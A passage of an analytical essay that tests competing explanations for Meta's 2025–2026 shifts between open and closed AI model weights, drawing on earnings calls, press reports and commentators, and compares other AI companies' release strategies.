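Meta benefits when models get cheaper, whoever makes them, but other companies' free models have evidently not met all its needs. On the July 2026 earnings call, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons its expenses had grown. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies count when they charge for access, so Meta was paying more for other companies' AI while free models were widely available. Keegan and Molla, in *Reports*, also relay press accounts that Meta used rival models in training its new AI.

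### Competition for attention

In all of these arguments, AI models make Meta's apps more valuable or cheaper to run. But people can also talk to a chatbot instead of opening Instagram, which makes the chatbot a substitute. Armstrong raised this objection when Llama 3.1 came out. He wrote that although Meta did not sell access to models, it did sell advertisers the time people spent on its apps, which AI models might reduce. He mentioned Character.AI, a service for talking with imitations of celebrities and fictional characters, which claimed in October 2023 that its 3.5 million users spent two hours a day on it. Free model weights make it cheaper to start services like this.

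In his June 2025 article, Thompson conceded that the risks were "probably bigger than I appreciated." He wrote that chatbots were already taking up huge amounts of attention, and that even time spent with Meta's own assistant took time away from formats better suited to advertising. He still thought Meta would handle this better than Google, because people expect search results to be objective and reliable but don't expect that of Meta.

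After the disappointing launch of Llama 4, Zuckerberg personally contacted hundreds of AI researchers and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars to join Meta. Thompson took this apparent desperation as his main evidence that Meta's core business was in more danger than he had realized. That inference is reasonable, but Zuckerberg could have made the same offers because he saw a very large opportunity. Thompson acknowledged that the danger and the opportunity were connected, since a company with so much to gain from AI also has a lot to lose by getting it wrong.

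Meta's figures for 2026 do not yet show the loss of attention that Thompson feared. Li said on the July call that time spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, and time spent watching video on Facebook by 9%. Xinhua put daily users across Meta's apps in September at 3.64 billion, up 3%. Chatbots may still have slowed this growth, and younger or wealthier users may be behaving differently from the rest.

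Even if chatbots start to take time from Instagram, only the loss caused by Meta's releases is a cost of openness. ChatGPT was popular and had a free version before Llama 2 came out, so releasing Llama probably did little to increase its use. The releases would more likely take time from Instagram by enabling new services that could not have afforded a closed model. But at the third quarter's rate, Meta earns about $252 billion a year from advertising, so losing only 0.4% of one year's advertising revenue to such services would cancel the $1 billion benefit in the break-even example.

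## Whether Meta and other companies behaved as the theory predicts

Meta released its models openly through 2025 and made little money selling access to them, so most explanations of its openness fitted the facts equally well. In 2026 it closed its leading models, began to charge for them, and then opened some again. The explanations can now be compared because they differ on when a company should close its models.

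### What each explanation predicts

According to the complement theory, Meta gives its models away because it earns its money elsewhere. If so, Meta should keep its models open while it sells no access to them, and it would have a reason to close them if it started selling access. Zuckerberg said roughly this to Patel in 2024, when he worried about Meta commoditizing itself.

According to the catching-up account, a company opens its models when it is behind, because few customers will pay for the second-best model and rivals have little to learn from it, and closes them when it expects to lead. In the inequality B > R + H, being behind lowers R, the revenue given up, and H, the help to competitors. The complement account is mainly about B, the benefit of openness, and about R being small. The two accounts can therefore both be true, but they lead to different predictions for a company that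 is behind and wants to sell access, as Meta was in 2026.

If Meta releases its models openly on principle, it should continue to do so even when this is bad for its business. Zuckerberg had always made an exception for dangerous models, so withholding one for safety reasons would be consistent with that principle.

A fourth possibility is that openness wins political support. If so, we would expect Meta to promote openness hardest when officials are deciding what to do about open models, and to present its own models as good for the United States.

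### Meta's releases from April 2025 to October 2026

The Llama family had a middling reception among users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). After Llama 4's poor launch, Meta put its newly hired researchers in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would keep opening some of its work, and Engadget suspected in *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* that he was preparing for a much less open future.

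| Date | Model | Weights at launch | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open, under Meta's own licence | Download; hosts' services |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's chat site; API for selected users |
| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid public API |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | Paid public API; Muse Code |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, under Apache 2.0 | Download |
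| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Paid public API; Muse Code |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, under Meta's own licence | Download; hosts' services |

When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It released them as Muse Spark Open about nine weeks later. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's PyTorch team, confirms that Muse Spark Open is the August model with extra safety training.

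Meta kept Muse Wonder closed. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes Muse Wonder and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable models, available only through Meta's own services. Three days later, Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The claim in that title would have been false if Muse Wonder had also been open.

### Closing the weights before selling access

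Meta began withholding the weights of its best model three months before it opened a paid API to the public. The simplest form of the complement account is wrong about those months, because Meta withheld the weights while selling hardly any access to its models.

The explanation still works if Meta closed Muse Spark's weights because it planned to charge for the model later. This is reasonable, since a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. If Meta had released the weights in April, Groq and other hosts could have been selling access to the model at close to cost by July, and Meta would have had to match their prices.

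The repair needs evidence that Meta had such a plan, though, or it could excuse any closure. *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (Willison, 2026) mentions a private API preview for selected users at the April launch, so Meta was at least preparing to offer access. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), a Bloomberg report, also describes the new team's work as a turn towards models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for, but it was written in August, when Meta was already charging.

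Meta could also have closed Muse Spark for some other reason and then found that it had something to sell, which would fit the same order of events. Closing the model would then have caused the change in Meta's commercial interest rather than resulted from it. The private preview makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The catching-up account is harder to reconcile with Meta's closed release of Muse Spark in April. According to *Life After Llama*, the model led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and in agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with tools. Meta closed the weights even though it was behind in the areas that businesses were paying for. The account could still hold if Meta expected to lead soon, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls the model a first step in scaling up. But nearly every AI company says it expects its next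 model to do better, so an account that relies on private expectations is hard to prove wrong.

The April launch also conflicts with the principle account, but only partly. Zuckerberg gave up the earlier practice of opening Meta's best model at launch. However, he wrote on Threads that day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, as Ars Technica reported, and he kept that promise.

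### Thompson's advice in July 2026

Thompson's version of the complement account starts from what Meta sells. He returned to that subject in July 2026 with *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, an imaginary speech for Meta's next earnings call. In it, Zuckerberg admits that he spent years trying to own a platform for other companies' products when he should have appreciated his advertising business. He explains that a platform features third parties, while an advertising company wants the attention for itself.

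The imaginary Zuckerberg gives several reasons for spending so much on AI. AI threatens every purely digital company, and depending on someone else's models is risky. AI also helps Meta choose which ads and posts to show, and it will create many more places to show ads. He considers not selling AI products to businesses one of Meta's biggest advantages, and he leaves chatbots, work software and subscriptions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

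Thompson proposes that Meta rent out spare computing capacity, but only for short periods, so that it could take the capacity back at any time. The rent would fund more building and set a minimum return. Meta's own teams could reclaim the chips only if they could earn more with them than a tenant would pay.

The speech never mentions open weights. Thompson was answering investors' worries about spending, so the omission doesn't show that he had changed his mind. Still, in 2024 he had argued that openness made Meta's investments go further, and a speech defending those investments would have been a natural place to repeat that argument.

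The speech also shows how far Meta had moved from the company Thompson described in 2024. He observed then that Meta had no interest in selling access to its models. By August 2026 he was advising it not to, while Meta was selling access through a paid API and a coding tool. If his original argument depended on Meta not being in that business, Meta's closing of its best models supports his reasoning, even though it ended the policy he was explaining.

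### Opening models while selling them

Meta was selling access in August, and it opened one model and promised to open another. The simple form of the complement account does not predict this.

Meta did, however, protect the models it could charge most for. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a good home computer, and Meta trained it by distillation from Muse Spark. Glimmer scored 35 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Latent Space's *Muse Glimmer and Spark*. Muse Spark 1.2 scored about 57, according to Tenten. Few customers who need Muse Spark would be satisfied with Glimmer.

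Muse Spark 1.2 was a more significant model to give away. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, described it as Meta's most advanced model on the market when Zuckerberg promised the weights. By the time Meta released them, it was offering Muse Wonder to paying customers and had developed Muse Spark 1.3, which shares a base model with the open version. R is smaller for a model the company has already replaced.

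The delay also has an innocent explanation. A downloaded model lacks the other safeguards, such as filters, that surround a model on Meta's own servers, and PyTorch gives this as the reason for the additional safety training. That training would have taken time whatever Meta's motive for the release.

Safety is a weaker explanation for the difference between the licences. Glimmer was released under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use a model commercially. The licence for Muse Spark Open has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms," under which many developers, though evidently not all, can use it for free. Meta put the stricter commercial terms on the model that could have cost it more sales, which a company acting purely on principle would have less reason to do.

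Openness costs Meta money, but it also deprives Meta of training data, which its prices show it values. When Muse Spark 1.2 came out, Meta offered a cheap tier to customers who let it train future models on their prompts and the answers. The discount was 12.5-fold on input and 21.25-fold on output, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. The cheap tier cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, so the standard prices must have been $1.25 and $4.25, and Meta gave up 92% and 95% of them in exchange for the data. Meta gets no such data from people who download the weights and run them on their own machines.

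A company that sells access to its model can keep the price low. Osmani, who regretted that Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, praised its price and collected comments from developers who found it much cheaper than a competing model. A closed but cheap Muse Spark could still help commoditize a complement by adding competition, as Varian suggested. But ordinary latecomers also use cheap APIs to win customers, so the low price is poor evidence for either motive.

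The models Meta opened do not fit Thompson's argument about cheaper content, because Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, though they accept images, are built mainly for coding and agents. They fit the argument about cheaper computing better. Meta released Muse Spark Open with low-level code written in Helion, a programming language from the PyTorch project, and the same code ran on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Outsiders who improve the code could lower Meta's costs and help it switch between chip suppliers. So far, Meta's own engineers have achieved the only gain on AMD's chips, a 3% increase in overall speed.

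Meta also advertised that the model could run on two of Apple's desktop computers. Thompson suspected in 2023 that Meta was reluctant to help Apple, but if so, it no longer was by then.

### Siegler's explanation of the reversal

Meta maintained that it had never abandoned openness and had only needed to reset its efforts. In *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, Siegler thought this was partly true and partly "gaslighting." In Siegler's view, Meta closed its models because the closed approach seemed to have won, and returned to openness because the market had changed.

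He pointed to several changes. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic, and Anthropic was facing a backlash and a conflict with the Trump administration. Chinese companies had come close to the frontier with open models that cost far less to use, at a time when American businesses were worried about their AI bills. Those businesses could run Chinese models on American clouds, which made open weights a practical alternative. No leading American lab was fully committed to openness at the frontier, which gave Meta an opportunity.

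Siegler's explanation is more specific than the catching-up account. He doubted that Meta would have said much about openness if it had been in the lead, or if OpenAI and Anthropic had still been far ahead. In his view, Meta had to be behind and there also had to be demand for a good open model. That explains why Meta, which was behind in both months, could be closed in April but partly open in August. However, he came up with this explanation after seeing both decisions, which makes it weaker.

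Siegler made one testable guess, about a model Meta was developing under the code name Watermelon. He expected that if it matched the frontier, Meta would keep the weights and use the model to distil an open one. Muse Wonder, the next model Meta presented as a frontier model, stayed closed, but the open model that followed three days later was the older Muse Spark, not one distilled from Muse Wonder. By mid-October his guess was half right, and the complement account would also have predicted that Meta would keep its frontier model closed.

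### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg explained the return to open models in *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay published the same day as Glimmer. He asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence, AI beyond human ability, or whether everyone will be able to direct it. He wants a balance of power in which many people and businesses have capable AI and can check one another. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he called open source a "positive and important force" against centralization.

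This is close to what he told Patel in 2024, before Meta had a model it wanted to sell, and that consistency is the best evidence that he means it. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open is also some evidence, because it allowed hosts such as Groq to sell the model without going through Meta's API.

But much of the essay is about access, which Meta could provide with closed models. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction in which those who want more computing power pay the lowest possible price. If the models were closed, Meta would keep the power to change or withdraw the service, which Zuckerberg had complained about when Apple held that power over Meta. His argument about the balance of power supports open weights more directly, but it applies most strongly to the best models, which Meta keeps closed.

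He could answer by pointing to safety. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. He could also argue that competition between companies, too, limits any one company's power. The essay supports having several frontier labs whose models have different values, and a strong closed model from Meta would add one more. This position is coherent, but it allows so many combinations of open and closed models that Meta's releases can hardly contradict it.

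The essay was also a political document. Nolan notes that it came with an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal and interviews with selected media outlets. In late July, Zuckerberg had told the Financial Times that banning advanced Chinese models was not an effective solution, and that he wanted the government to help American open models become the best in the world instead (The Next Web, 2026). He supported keeping export controls on chips, which hold back the Chinese companies that make competing open models, and opposed any policy that would delay American releases by even a month.

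Zuckerberg also defended distillation. The Trump administration had vowed to stop Chinese companies from using it on American models, and *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes his reply that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe." Meta doesn't need permission to distil its own models, as it did for Glimmer. But a right to learn from everyone's models would benefit a company that is behind more than it would benefit the leaders, so this part of the essay suits the catching-up account as well as the principle.

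Political advantage explains the timing of the releases and the emphasis on America better than it explains why Meta released the models at all. Zuckerberg had already promised open Muse models in April and made the argument about China in his 2024 letter. The debate in Washington probably made openness more valuable to Meta that summer, but Meta might have released the weights without it.

### Other companies, by what they sell

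Gwern's contrast between companies that sell model access and companies that don't is easier to judge with more than one company.

Nvidia fits the theory best, because it sells chips and gives away its Nemotron models, and anyone who runs an open model needs chips. It also headed the list of companies that signed a letter urging the government not to harm open models, and Siegler remarks that the first signatories had an obvious interest. Amazon is similar, since it rents out computing and has released an open model called Ergo. It can also earn money from computing when customers use someone else's open model, such as Muse Spark Open, which they can download through Amazon's cloud. But Amazon also sells access to closed models, so it would gain from their success too.

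OpenAI's behavior fits the complement account except for its release of the gpt-oss models, which the account neither ruled out nor predicted. Siegler describes OpenAI's and Google's open models as far less powerful than their frontier models and months behind them. By October, Meta had a similar policy, but with a stronger open model and a shorter delay. It had started to sell access and was behaving more like the companies that already did.

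Google keeps its Gemini models closed and opens the smaller Gemma models. An analyst could use the theory to explain openness by pointing to Google's advertising business, or closure by pointing to its sales of model access or the threat that chatbots pose to search. Google's behaviour therefore can't count for or against the theory unless the analyst decides beforehand which business matters most.

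Anthropic's position on open models is the opposite of Meta's, but it raises the same question about sincerity. Anthropic refused to sign the letter, citing the safety and security risks of opening frontier models. Siegler reports that many people thought the company was protecting its business, while others thought its leaders believed what they said. Anthropic has a commercial reason to see open weights as dangerous because it sells access to its models, and Meta's advertising business gives it a reason to see them as liberating. These incentives don't show that either company's belief is false.

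DeepSeek is the clearest exception. It sells access to its models through an API but also releases powerful models with open weights, so selling access does not by itself lead a company to keep its models closed. A better explanation is that DeepSeek is trying to catch up. A Chinese company trying to win foreign customers has to overcome their reluctance to send it their data, and open weights let them run the model elsewhere. Siegler noticed that Chinese companies were already adjusting their terms. Both accounts would predict this, catching up because the companies need openness less as they approach the frontier, and the complement theory because their models become worth more to sell.
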